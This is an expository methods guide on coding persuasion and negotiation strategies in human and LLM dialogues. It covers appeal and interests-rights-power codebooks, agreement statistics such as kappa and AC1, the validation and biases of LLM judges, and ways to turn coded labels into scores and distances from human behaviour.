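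Some labels cover more than their names suggest. In the sample dialogue, a persuader explains that donors can sponsor a child and adds, "You choose the location." The coders marked this as a credibility appeal, though it gives no reason to trust anyone. This broad definition may help explain why credibility appeals outnumber logical ones by more than two to one. Wang and colleagues also give "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today" as an example of a logical appeal, but it is emotional by the test above.

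Two labels cover stories. Emotion appeal includes "telling stories to involve participants", while personal story covers accounts of someone's donation or of good outcomes for the people it helped. Read literally, these definitions put a story about a child in danger under emotion appeal and one about a child whom the charity rescued under personal story. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that assigns the labels automatically, and its main errors involved personal stories, some of which it labelled as emotion appeals. They attribute this to the sentimental words in such stories, but the overlapping definitions probably contributed. The personal story label also includes statements that aren't stories, such as "I like to give a little money to charity each month", which describes a habit rather than an event.

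Evaluators can't calculate a reliable storytelling rate from the 91 sentences coded as personal stories, about 2% of the total. That count misses an unknown number of stories among the 237 emotion appeals and includes some sentences that aren't stories.

Only donation information had a statistically significant link with donating. Its coefficient of 0.31 means that each one-unit increase in the strategy measure multiplies the odds of a donation by about 1.36, which would raise a 50% chance of donating to about 58%. Wang and colleagues suggest that practical instructions make people feel able to act. They also offer another explanation, that people who had already decided to donate asked how to do it and the persuader answered. The result could also be due to chance, since ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if no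 strategy has any effect.

Personal story had a larger coefficient, 0.36, but it was not significant, probably because such sentences are rare and the analysis covered only 252 persuadees, so the data don't show that stories fail to persuade. Emotion appeals had almost no link with donating on average. They were associated with more donations among extroverts, but Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into that result. The study measured the amount people finally entered rather than the amount they promised in the chat, which matters because 88 of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate during the conversation then gave nothing.

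A scheme with only the four appeal labels would put donation information under "none of these", so the profile would omit the one strategy that significantly predicted donations.

### The same words in Diplomacy and in debates

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each running a European power, negotiate in private and then submit secret orders to their armies. Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, used ethos, logos and pathos to classify what players write to each other. Their labels are as follows:

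- **Ethos** covers information about moves. This includes the speaker's own plans, proposals about what the recipient should do, counter-offers, requests for clarification and news about other players.
- **Logos** covers reasoning, which includes speculating about future moves, justifying a move and looking back on one with hindsight.
- **Pathos** covers friendliness, such as banter, thanks, compliments, reassurance, apologies and personal information.

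Jaidka and colleagues count information about moves as ethos because sharing it can establish the player as a credible partner. This makes sense in Diplomacy, where revealing a plan is risky. But it also means that "Are you willing to tell me what your plans are" counts as ethos, although the writer is asking for information and hasn't given any. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) later adapted the same definitions into eight tactics in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*.

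Jaidka and colleagues applied the reasoning label to 79% of the Diplomacy sentences on which annotators agreed well enough, while logical appeals made up 7.5% of the persuaders' sentences in PersuasionForGood, where people ask for donations. These percentages aren't directly comparable. Jaidka and colleagues count "Why would France help us?" as reasoning because it speculates about another player, which players do for much of the game, and they allow several labels per sentence. The 79% also covers only 11,032 of 16,000 sentences, and those on which annotators disagreed might have contained less reasoning. Senders had marked all 16,000 as truthful, and the researchers had removed sentences with fewer than five words.

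Players in these games also recorded whether they believed each message. After controlling for the other labels, Jaidka and colleagues found that players were less likely to believe messages that discussed the sender's own moves or were friendly. They suggest, after seeing this result, that such messages offer the recipient little of use. One of the features they label as ethos was therefore associated with lower trust, so a high ethos rate in their data doesn't mean the speaker was credible.

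Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, object that researchers use "logos" to mean sometimes evidence and sometimes reasoning. They split it into causal arguments, which point to the consequences of an action, and empirical arguments, which offer statistics, sources, examples or anecdotes. A story about a nephew would therefore be labelled empirical. They keep emotional arguments, add moral arguments about right and wrong, and have no separate label for credibility. Their emotional label covers language that expresses a feeling as well as language that evokes one, so "I'm furious" would count.

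Nearly identical sentences can get different labels even when one study takes its scheme from another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, built a chatbot that used the strategies from PersuasionForGood to ask 790 people for donations. They sorted the chatbot's questions into personal and non-personal ones, and gave "Have you donated to a charity before?" as an example of a non-personal question. Wang and colleagues had listed almost the same question as personal, even though the two papers share several authors.

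Comparing percentages across studies therefore means little until the reader has checked each study's definitions. Two models may have behaved identically even if one paper reports ethos in half of its model's messages and another reports it in 5%.

### What a codebook has to settle

Besides defining the labels in a codebook, the evaluator has to choose how much text to label at a time, how many labels each piece can get, and whether labels have degrees.

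Sentences are usually a better unit than turns for counting appeals, because one turn may contain a reason, a plea and an offer. If coders label whole turns, a single emotional sentence makes the whole turn count as emotional, and a model that writes long turns will seem to use every appeal in every turn. But many sentences make sense only in context. "Twelve years" is not an appeal on its own, but it is a credential when it answers "How long have you been doing this?" Coders can label single sentences while reading the whole conversation, but the codebook should specify whether they may look ahead as well as back, because coders who know that the buyer eventually won may start seeing persuasive moves everywhere.

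The codebook must also specify whether a sentence can have several labels. With one label each, the percentages add up to 100 and are easy to compare, but coders have to choose between labels when a sentence makes two appeals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can fit several of their categories, and for simplicity they had their classifier predict only the most salient one. Using single labels mainly undercounts appeals that tend to accompany others. Stories are often emotional, so if coders regularly judge the emotion more salient, a model that tells many stories may have a storytelling rate near zero.

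Present-or-absent labels are the simplest to apply, but they give a passing "sadly" the same code as a paragraph about a weeping child. A scale from 0 to 2 can separate them, with 0 for absent, 1 for present but minor and 2 for the main way the sentence tries to persuade. But coders can then also disagree about where minor ends and main begins. Averaging the scores assumes that two minor appeals are worth one main appeal, which nobody has shown.

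A scale can also measure how certain the coder is that a strategy is present. Ji and colleagues use five points that run from "definitely not using" a strategy to "definitely using" it, with "uncertain" in the middle, and convert them to a range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the coder can't tell whether the strategy is there, not that the appeal is half as strong.

### A coded refund dispute

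The following dispute is invented. Under the codebook, coders apply the four tests above to each sentence. They may read everything said so far and give a sentence more than one label.

| | Speaker | Sentence | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | The listing says Kobe Bryant, but there's no name on the shirt you sent. | Logical |
| 2 | Buyer | Why won't you refund me? | None |
| 3 | Seller | I've been in this trade for twelve years without a single complaint. | Credibility |
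| 4 | Seller | All sales are final, and the listing says so. | Logical |
| 5 | Buyer | My nephew cried when he opened it, and after twelve years in trade you know a wrong item means a refund. | All four |
| 6 | Buyer | Refund me by Friday or I'll dispute the payment with my bank. | None |
| 7 | Seller | I'll give you half back if you take your review down. | None |
| 8 | Buyer | Fine, half will do. | None |

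Three labels apply to sentence 5. It uses storytelling because the nephew opening the parcel and crying is a particular event beyond the transaction. It is an emotional appeal because that event would plausibly make the seller feel guilty. It is also a logical appeal because the buyer's conclusion follows from a general rule, "A wrong item means a refund", although the buyer does nothing to support the rule.

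The credibility label is the hard one to decide. The seller has just boasted of twelve years in the trade, and the buyer is now citing the seller as the expert on refunds. The label applies because the definition covers grounds for trusting a cited source. A coder who followed Aristotle and looked only at the speaker's character would leave it off. A coder who saw the sentence by itself might read "you know" as "one knows", think that the buyer had the twelve years of experience, and apply the same label because of that misreading. The mistake wouldn't change the profile, but it would matter if the evaluator later used the credibility appeals to check whether a model invents credentials.

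On a scale from 0 to 2, a reasonable coder might give sentence 5 a 2 for emotion and a 1 for each of the others. If the codebook allowed only one label, emotional would be a fair choice, but another coder could defend storytelling or logical. The buyer's profile changes with the rules as follows:

| Rule | Logical | Emotional | Credibility | Storytelling | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, several labels | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
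| Sentences, one label | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Turns, several labels | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every row of the table codes the same five sentences from the buyer. Storytelling's share is zero when each sentence gets one label, and a third when the unit is the turn. Real transcripts are longer, so a single sentence affects the result less, but the rules will still produce different results.

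Using other researchers' definitions would change the result again. Jaidka and colleagues' definitions would probably place the buyer's question under ethos because it seeks clarification, and the threat to go to the bank there too because it states a plan, though neither gives the seller any reason to trust the buyer. Ji and colleagues' scheme would classify the anecdote about the nephew's tears as empirical as well as emotional, since an anecdote is a kind of evidence.

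### Offers, threats and questions

Four of the eight sentences have no appeal label, including the threat, the offer and the acceptance that ended the dispute. The appeal labels describe how people support a claim, but they don't cover moves such as threats and offers, which change the other side's options. Someone who read only the labeled sentences would know that the buyer mentioned a crying child, but not why the seller offered half the money.

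Disputes contain many such moves. Hale and colleagues explain that disputants often become entrenched and try to overpower the other side by claiming that it violated their rights or by threatening harm. In the KODIS dispute quoted earlier, neither the buyer's warning to expect more bad reviews nor the seller's promise to contact every other seller passes any of the four tests.

The interests, rights and power scheme handles this better. It builds on a framework by William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg, in which parties to a dispute can discuss what each of them needs (interests), argue about who is right under some rule or standard (rights), or try to force the other side to give way (power). *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation* (Brett, Shapiro and Lytle, 1998) examines how negotiators respond to one another's moves. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023)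 used eight categories from that work to build a system for practising conflicts with a chatbot. Most of the examples below come from the invented dispute.

| Category | Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Cooperative | Wants, needs and concerns, including questions about them | Why won't you refund me? |
| Positive expectations | Cooperative | Shared goals and similarities | We both want this over with. |
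| Proposal | Cooperative | A concrete suggestion for a settlement | I'll give you half back if you take your review down. |
| Concession | Cooperative | A change of position in response to a proposal | Fine, half will do. |
| Facts | Neutral | Information about the situation or its history, and requests for it | The listing says Kobe Bryant, but there's no name on the shirt. |
| Procedural | Neutral | Greetings and talk about how to proceed | Can we sort out the refund first? |
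| Rights | Competitive | Appeals to fixed rules and standards | All sales are final, and the listing says so. |
| Power | Competitive | Threats and coercion | Refund me by Friday or I'll dispute the payment with my bank. |

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* adds a residual category for anything else, and the seller's twelve years without a complaint would probably go there. The scheme has no category for credentials or pity. Sentence 5 would most likely be coded as a rights claim because it mentions the refund rule, and the mention of the nephew would not be recorded. An evaluator who wants to record both the offer and the mention of the nephew has to code the transcript twice.

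Using both schemes also separates the basis of a claim from how the speaker tries to get the other side to accept it. The interests, rights and power label identifies the basis, and the appeal labels identify the method of persuasion. For example, "All sales are final" and "a wrong item means a refund" are both rights claims, but the seller supports the first by citing the text of the listing, while the buyer supports the second by mentioning a crying child and complimenting the seller's experience.

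The order of the moves also matters. Brett and colleagues found that the more often negotiators answered one contentious message with another, the more one-sided their agreements tended to be. *The Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power To Resolve Disputes* (1999), by the same three researchers, describes talks as cycling among the three approaches and discusses when a negotiator can use rights and power effectively. A strategy profile doesn't record order, so a buyer who makes one threat at the start looks the same as a buyer who makes one after four insults. The personality study therefore also measures how often a speaker answers a competitive turn with another, which requires coding each turn separately.

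The grouping into cooperative and competitive moves comes from advice on settling conflicts, and it can mislead when an evaluator uses it to judge a model. Politely citing a consumer law counts as competitive, as does threatening to ruin the seller. If the law does entitle the buyer to a refund, a model that never mentioned it would look more cooperative but serve its user worse. The definitions also count the seller's take-it-or-leave-it offer in the KODIS dispute as cooperative, because it is a concrete suggestion for a settlement. Most readers would call it an ultimatum, so the codebook needs a rule for such offers.

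Questions are still hard to classify under every scheme. "Why won't you refund me?" could be a sincere attempt to learn what worries the seller, a request for facts or an accusation. Wang and colleagues classify some questions as persuasive strategies. In the chatbot experiment, Shi and colleagues found that people who thought the bot was human were more likely to donate, and that this difference was especially noticeable when the bot asked personal questions. Coding every question as "none" would hide this kind of persuasion.

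Counting words takes less work than coding strategies, but the two methods can rank the same model very differently. A word count might, for instance, treat "must" and "policy" as signs of a rights claim. Kwon and colleagues used both methods to compare four models with people in the KODIS dispute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least similar to people when measured by word lists chosen to reflect interests, rights and power, but the most similar when measured by coded strategies.

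## Who does the coding and how well coders agree

Once the codebook is finished, someone has to apply it to hundreds or thousands of sentences. Evaluators can train a few coders (usually research assistants), pay crowd workers on a website such as Prolific, or use an LLM judge.

Trained coders cost the most. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, estimate that coding a reasonably sized dataset takes months and many thousands of dollars. They think this helps explain why they found only 96 studies in major economics journals from 2000 to 2025 that quantified what participants wrote to one another. Trained coders can discuss a disputed sentence and agree on a rule for the next one. But Friedman, Cho and colleagues (2024) note in *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* that human coders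 are prone to fatigue and drift. Drift means that a coder gradually changes how they apply a label, so a sentence that counted as an emotional appeal in the first week might not count in the sixth.

Crowd workers are easier to hire in large numbers, but they get little training and often disagree. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked people on Prolific to label themes in community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Agreement was low to medium, depending on the theme. Workers also failed about 12% of the comprehension checks, which used examples that nearly everyone in an earlier group had labelled the same way. To handle disagreement and mistakes, evaluators usually give each item to several workers and take a majority vote.

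An LLM judge is much cheaper than human coders. Kwon and colleagues spent about $35 to label roughly 1,250 disputes, or three cents each, and Baranski and colleagues spent less than a fifth as much on models as on research assistants. A model doesn't get tired, but it can give the same sentence different labels on different runs. It also makes some mistakes that people rarely do. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, skipped some of the sentences that Friedman and colleagues gave it and corrected the grammar of others. In Baranski and colleagues' data, participants had invented shorthand for common ideas, which the research assistants understood and the models repeatedly misread. Coding more transcripts won't average out that kind of misreading, because it recurs in every transcript.

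### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of units to which two coders give the same label. It can be high even if neither coder is paying attention, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa therefore subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

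For a yes-or-no label, suppose coder A says yes to a share *a* of the sentences and coder B to a share *b*. In kappa, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), the rate at which they would be expected to agree if each gave as many yeses as before but chose the sentences at random.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of *a* and *b*. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales, such as a score from 0 to 2 for the strength of an appeal. All three measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

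The measures can differ widely when an appeal is rare. Suppose two coders look for storytelling in 100 sentences:

| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A says yes | 2 | 4 |
| Coder A says no | 4 | 90 |

The two coders agree on 92 of the 100 sentences, so percentage agreement is 0.92. Each says yes to 6% of them, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Alpha is also about 0.29. AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

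The coders agree on how rare storytelling is but not on where it occurs. Of the ten sentences that at least one coder marked, both marked only two. The high AC1 mostly reflects the 90 sentences that neither marked. A coder who answered "no" to every sentence would agree with coder A 94% of the time and get an AC1 of 0.94, both higher than coder B's scores, but would have a kappa of zero.

An evaluator who reports a storytelling rate needs to know whether the coders can find stories. Defenders of AC1 object that kappa is too low here, because recognising that a sentence contains no story takes skill and kappa counts most of that agreement as chance. Their objection is fair if the question is instead how often a randomly chosen label is right.

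The kappa of 0.29 is uncertain because it depends on very few sentences. If coder B changed one "no" to match coder A's "yes", kappa would rise to 0.42. The evaluator should have both people code more sentences, and publish the four counts for each label alongside any agreement statistic. The disagreement can also be invisible in the strategy profile, since both coders would report a storytelling rate of 6%. The rate would be 2% if the evaluator counted only sentences that both marked, and 10% if one coder's mark were enough. With coding this uncertain, a rate of 5% for one model and 8% for another is very weak evidence that the models differ.

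Researchers often read a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement, and PersuasionForGood reports an alpha above 0.70 for its coders. For automatic coders, many papers instead give an F1 score, which leaves out the sentences that neither coder marked. For one label, F1 is twice the number of sentences both coders marked, divided by the total number of marks the two coders made. In the example above, F1 is 4/12, or 0.33.

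### Setting up an LLM judge

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Put the codebook in the prompt, including the rules for hard cases. Çelebi and Penczynski (2025) tested whether instructions written for human coders could serve as prompts with moderate changes, and Baranski and colleagues report that the resulting labels agreed well with people's.
2. Add labelled examples. These should include real sentences from transcripts, with the sentences around them, as well as borderline cases and sentences with no appeal.
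3. Fix the output format. The model might return each sentence's number, its exact text and its labels, so that a program can check for skipped or altered sentences.
4. Have at least two people label a test set independently, before they see any of the model's labels. The evaluator can use one part of this set to improve the prompt, but should keep the rest aside for the final measurement.
5. Run the model on all the transcripts without changing the prompt or the model version.

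Since a model's labels can vary between runs, Friedman and colleagues had a model code every transcript five times and accepted a label only if it came up at least three times. They left the remaining sentences for a person to code. Baranski and colleagues ran three different models five times each and took the most common answer. They found that extra runs of the same model added little because it mostly gave the same answers. Adding other models helped a little more, though the models shared some biases. A model can therefore give the same answer five times and still be wrong. In August 2026, the same three researchers, Baranski, Cooper and Lee, released software for this kind of coding, which they describe in *CAT* (2026). It includes a template for writing the codebook.

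### The Vanderbilt negotiation coder

Friedman and colleagues started building an automatic coder for negotiation transcripts at Vanderbilt University in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. They took their categories from *NegotiAct*, a 47-code scheme that Elisabeth Jäckel and colleagues published in 2022. Human coders using it had reached a kappa of 0.80 on 18 videotaped negotiations. The Vanderbilt team dropped a few codes, such as lying, that nobody could apply from a transcript alone. A model with nearly all the others would not run, so they merged and cut codes until they had 18 and an "other" category. The codes include offers, questions about priorities, threats and hostility. The closest code to a logical appeal is "substantiation", and there is no code for credibility or storytelling.

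They first tested models on example sentences that Jäckel and ChatGPT had written to illustrate each code, and later on real transcripts:

| Model and method | Tested on | Match with intended or human label |
|---|---|---|
| BERT or BART, given only the names of the codes | Example sentences | About 20% |
| BERT, with further training on examples | Example sentences | 61% |
| GPT-4, with definitions and examples in the prompt | Example sentences | 86% |
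| Claude 1, same method | Example sentences | 93% |
| Claude 2, same method and an improved prompt | Example sentences | 96% |
| Claude 2, same method | Four real transcripts | 30% |
| Claude 2, with five human-coded transcripts in the prompt | Transcripts of the same simulation | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus, same method with adjustments | Transcripts of the same simulation | 73% |
| Claude 3 Opus, same method | Transcripts of two other simulations | 65% |

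BERT and BART are small language models from Google and Meta that predate today's chatbots. The last three rows use a different scheme with 13 codes, because the team needed a large set of transcripts that people had already coded.

The fall from 96% to 30% is the most useful result for anyone building an LLM judge. The example sentences were clear and complete, while people in real negotiations break off, hint and refer back to earlier remarks. A judge that does well on a codebook's own examples may still fail on transcripts. Putting real transcripts in the prompt, telling the model who was speaking and having it consider the surrounding sentences helped. Describing the negotiation's parties and issues didn't help, and asking the model to explain each choice lowered the match by a few points.

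Friedman and colleagues also tested whether the model or the original coders were right when they disagreed. They showed newly trained coders both labels for 100 such cases, in varied order and without saying which came from the model. The new coders preferred the model's label 68% of the time. The model had matched the original coders in 73% of cases, and counting it as right in 68% of the other 27% gives 91%, which the team offers as its true accuracy. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the model and the original coders were never both wrong. For the two other simulations, the team's estimate was 82%, which implies that the new coders sided with the model in only about half the disagreements.

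The lab has since built more coding models on Claude Opus and Sonnet and opened them to other researchers' transcripts, according to IACMR's seminar announcement, *Building an AI Model for Transcript Coding*. More importantly, researchers' expectations of automatic coders have changed. Friedman and colleagues had no clear answer to how much agreement is enough. Baranski and colleagues propose that a model should agree with people about as well as two teams of people agree with each other, and that its labels should lead to the same conclusions as people's labels. They had new research assistants recode the messages from three published experiments. The average kappa was 0.750 between the models and the new assistants, and 0.682 between the new assistants and the original coders. This comparison somewhat favours the models because they worked from the same materials as the new assistants,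 while the original teams had used various methods.

On the second test, the models' labels led to the same main conclusions as the published labels. In one experiment, for example, players were more likely to reach the best joint outcome when one of them had promised something, and this held whether people or models identified the promises. Some finer results appeared only after the researchers explained the participants' shorthand in the prompt. Baranski and colleagues therefore advise having people code part of every dataset.

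### How the KODIS studies checked their labels

Kwon and colleagues used an LLM judge to sort the moves in the jersey dispute into interests, rights, power and related categories. To check the labels, they trained two undergraduates and one of the authors as annotators. The three first coded 25 of the disputes themselves, but their agreement was low. The researchers then showed them labels from GPT-4o instead and asked them to mark each one correct or incorrect.

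On this new task, agreement was at least 0.80 in every category on A-Kappa, a variant of kappa that adjusts for one answer being much more common than another. Kwon and colleagues conclude that coding by a language model is reliable. To build a set of right answers, they kept the labels that the annotators accepted and discussed the ones that the annotators rejected. GPT-4.1 matched 81% of these answers, with F1 scores from 0.67 for positive expectations to 0.88 for facts, and it then coded the whole dataset.

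The annotators saw the model's labels while coding, which can inflate agreement in two ways. First, accepting a label is easier than choosing one. One annotator might have coded the seller's sentence "All sales are final, and the listing says so" as a rights claim and another as a fact. If the model suggests "rights", both may find that reasonable and mark it correct, so they agree even though they would have chosen different labels. The A-Kappa scores measure how far people agree that the model's labels are acceptable, so they don't show whether people would choose the same labels independently.

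The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever answer one sees first. Schroeder and colleagues measured it in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. Some worked without help, while others saw suggested labels from GPT-4 or Meta's Llama and were free to ignore them. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 when the researchers took the unaided majority's labels as the truth to 0.79 when they used the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, even though GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. The suggestions also made people agree with one another more, because they had all seen the same ones, and changed the results. One reason for getting vaccinated, basing the decision on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19.

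Those annotators were crowd workers labelling themes, and trained students may be harder to sway. But the students also had a narrower task. They judged a single proposed label, while the crowd workers chose from a list with suggestions beside it. The 81% accuracy figure has the same weakness, because GPT-4o supplied many of the labels that counted as correct.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* describes the same procedure and gives identical A-Kappa scores for all nine categories, so it appears to rest on the same human check and adds no independent support. GPT-4o also did the final coding in that study, so its labels were compared partly with its own earlier suggestions. The paper acknowledges that people validated only some of the labels.

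Both studies also used the labels to compare people with models, but all 25 disputes the annotators checked were between people. Models write longer, more polished messages, which the judge may code more or less accurately than people's. A sounder check would have people code transcripts from both groups without seeing any suggestions. Two trained raters coded without suggestions in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025), and the researchers then compared ChatGPT's codes with theirs. If the raters disagree, the codebook probably needs clearer rules, as the low agreement among the KODIS annotators suggested when they coded directly.

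### Arguing well and judging arguments

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025) used 51 debates to test whether models that argue persuasively are also good at recognising persuasion in others. In 38 of the debates, a person debated an OpenAI model on a topic they had chosen, and in the other 13, two models debated each other. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that any of the debaters were AI, assessed the arguments. They judged, for instance, whether each argument gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and how convincing the argument was, and they named a winner for each debate. Four other models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek R1) made the same assessments.

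Of the people who debated a version of GPT-4 that followed rules for educational debate, 11% said they had changed their position. When the researchers played recordings to small audiences, listeners who didn't know about the AI reported changing their minds in 62% of cases, compared with about 34% for listeners who knew or had been warned. These figures come from only 15 listeners and rely on self-reports.

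The judging models did much worse. They matched the human labels up to 81% of the time, but their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, ranged from 0 to 0.6. The human annotators averaged 0.86 with one another on the same questions. As in the storytelling example, the percentage was high largely because some labels were very common, and the models tended to overuse a single label. The models' verdicts were also less consistent with their own scores than people's were. On average, they picked the debater they had given the most points as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

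De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models don't understand the debates, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that these models did not apply this codebook as the annotators did. A model could follow a debate well and still use a five-point scale differently from people. The results on winners are especially weak, because the human annotators' agreement with each other was just 0.41. GPT-4o named the second speaker, usually the AI, as the winner in 55% of debates, while people did so in 37%. Much of this apparent favouritism comes from draws, which people called in 24% of debates and GPT-4o in only 2%. Without the draws, the figures are 56% and 49%.

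All four judges are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may do better. Evaluators still have to test those models on the coding task itself, because a model that argues well doesn't necessarily code well.

### Length, formatting and family resemblance

Researchers have studied the biases of LLM judges mostly by having them choose the better of two answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. In some pairs, one answer was padded to nearly three times the length of the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 (0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) clearly favoured the longer answers, GPT-4o (−0.04) was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly favoured the shorter ones. A correction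 that assumes every judge favours long answers would therefore make some judges worse.

Formatting mattered more. When the content was identical, four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

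Model judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of freely downloadable models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four. No judge saw its own answers. Qwen's answers were the best overall, so even an unbiased judge would often favour them. The paper therefore compared the support each family got from its own judge with the average support it got from the other three. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The differences for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and they remained after controlling for length and for people's views of which answer was better.

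Fluency, meaning how predictable a text is to the judge, may partly explain the family effect. A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word given what came before, and on average these probabilities were about twice as high for answers from the judge's own family. Taking this into account shrank the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues stress that this statistical association doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

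The order of the answers may also affect which one a judge chooses, but the two studies seem to conflict on this. Soumik found almost no effect, while the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study reversed their choice in 55% of cases when the answers swapped places. Soumik used mostly newer models and tested order with two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. The harder comparisons in Awuni and colleagues' study are closer to real use.

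Soumik's most successful remedy has the judge score both answers on a list of criteria, reason step by step, and then repeat the process with the order reversed. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the smaller gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could be due to chance. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes two simpler methods. One adds a warning about a specific bias to the judge's prompt, and the other has the judge check its first verdict for bias and then decide again. Using judges from several families can reduce family preference, but in Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the make-up of a balanced panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes.

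None of these three studies tested labelling appeals, which is a different task from choosing the better answer, but similar biases could affect it. A long, polished sentence gives a judge more material to justify a label, and a judge may more readily identify an argument phrased like its own output. Evaluators can reduce these risks by removing formatting and model names, coding one sentence at a time, and using a judge from a model family that isn't being tested.

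Researchers should also check the judge's errors separately for each model. Suppose two models both make emotional appeals in 20% of their sentences, and the judge finds 90% of one model's appeals but only 70% of the other's. If the judge never mislabels other sentences as emotional appeals, it will report rates of 18% and 14%, and the first model will appear to make them more often. A single accuracy figure for all the transcripts would not show this error, so the human-labelled test set needs enough sentences from every model in the comparison.

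## Turning codes and deals into scores

To turn the labelled sentences and the record of each deal into scores, the evaluator has to decide what to count. Two reasonable choices can produce opposite rankings of the same two models.

### Counts and rates

Suppose model A makes 12 logical appeals in 40 sentences and model B makes 6 in 15. A has the higher raw count, so its counterpart heard more reasons, but reasons made up a larger share of what B said, at a rate of 40% compared with 30% for A.

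A model can raise both its count and its rate of tactics without persuading anyone. It can raise the count by talking more. In the Diplomacy games that Li and colleagues coded, the number of sentences a player sent correlated strongly with all eight tactics. Saying less can raise the rate, since a single sentence that gives a reason scores 100%.

The formula for a rate also affects the score. Li and colleagues give everything a speaker wrote in one round of talks a single label (1 for yes, 0 for no), then divide it by the number of sentences. A player who gives one reason in one sentence therefore scores 1 for reasoning, while a player who reasons through ten sentences scores 0.1.

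*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each feature by how often its cues appear, with diminishing returns. A program searches the text for these cues, such as "because" and "therefore" for causal reasoning. If it finds *r* matches per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the feature's score is 1 − e^(−0.5*r*). Two matches per 100 tokens give 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so further matches add little. A bad argument scores as well as a good one if it uses the cues as often, and Gong and colleagues stress that their scores describe rhetoric, not truth or logic.

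They also tried to predict from these scores which arguments had moved people's ratings of a claim by more than a point. Of the arguments their method picked out, 36% had done so, compared with about 33% of all the arguments in the test.

### Profiles and their distance from people

If **p**₁ is a model's strategy profile in the first dispute, **p**₂ in the second and so on, the mean profile over *N* disputes is:

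**m** = (**p**₁ + **p**₂ + … + **p**_N) / *N*

Each dispute counts equally here, however long it is. If a model makes logical appeals in 5 of its 10 sentences in one dispute and 4 of its 40 in another, its mean rate is 30%. Pooling the sentences would give 9 out of 50, or 18%.

Researchers often compare a model's mean profile **m** with people's mean profile **h**. With *J* appeals, the two usual measures are:

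Euclidean distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m_J − h_J)²]

cosine distance = 1 − (m₁h₁ + … + m_Jh_J) / (|**m**| × |**h**|)

Here |**m**| is the square root of the sum of the squared rates in **m**, and likewise for |**h**|. Euclidean distance depends on how far apart the rates are. Cosine distance depends only on the mix of appeals, so doubling every rate leaves it unchanged. These invented profiles show the difference:

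| | Logical | Emotional | Credibility | Storytelling | Euclidean distance from people | Cosine distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Model X | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 0 |
| Model Y | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Model X makes every appeal twice as often as people do. Its cosine distance from them is therefore zero, but its Euclidean distance from them is larger than model Y's.

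Both distances measure how closely a model resembles people, not how skilled it is. A model that argues much better than people and one that argues much worse can be equally far from them. The human average in KODIS also includes people who traded insults and walked away, so a model could match it exactly without persuading anyone. Li and colleagues trained models on messages that human players had sent before gaining territory, which moved the models' profiles closer to people's. They did not test whether the models then won more games.

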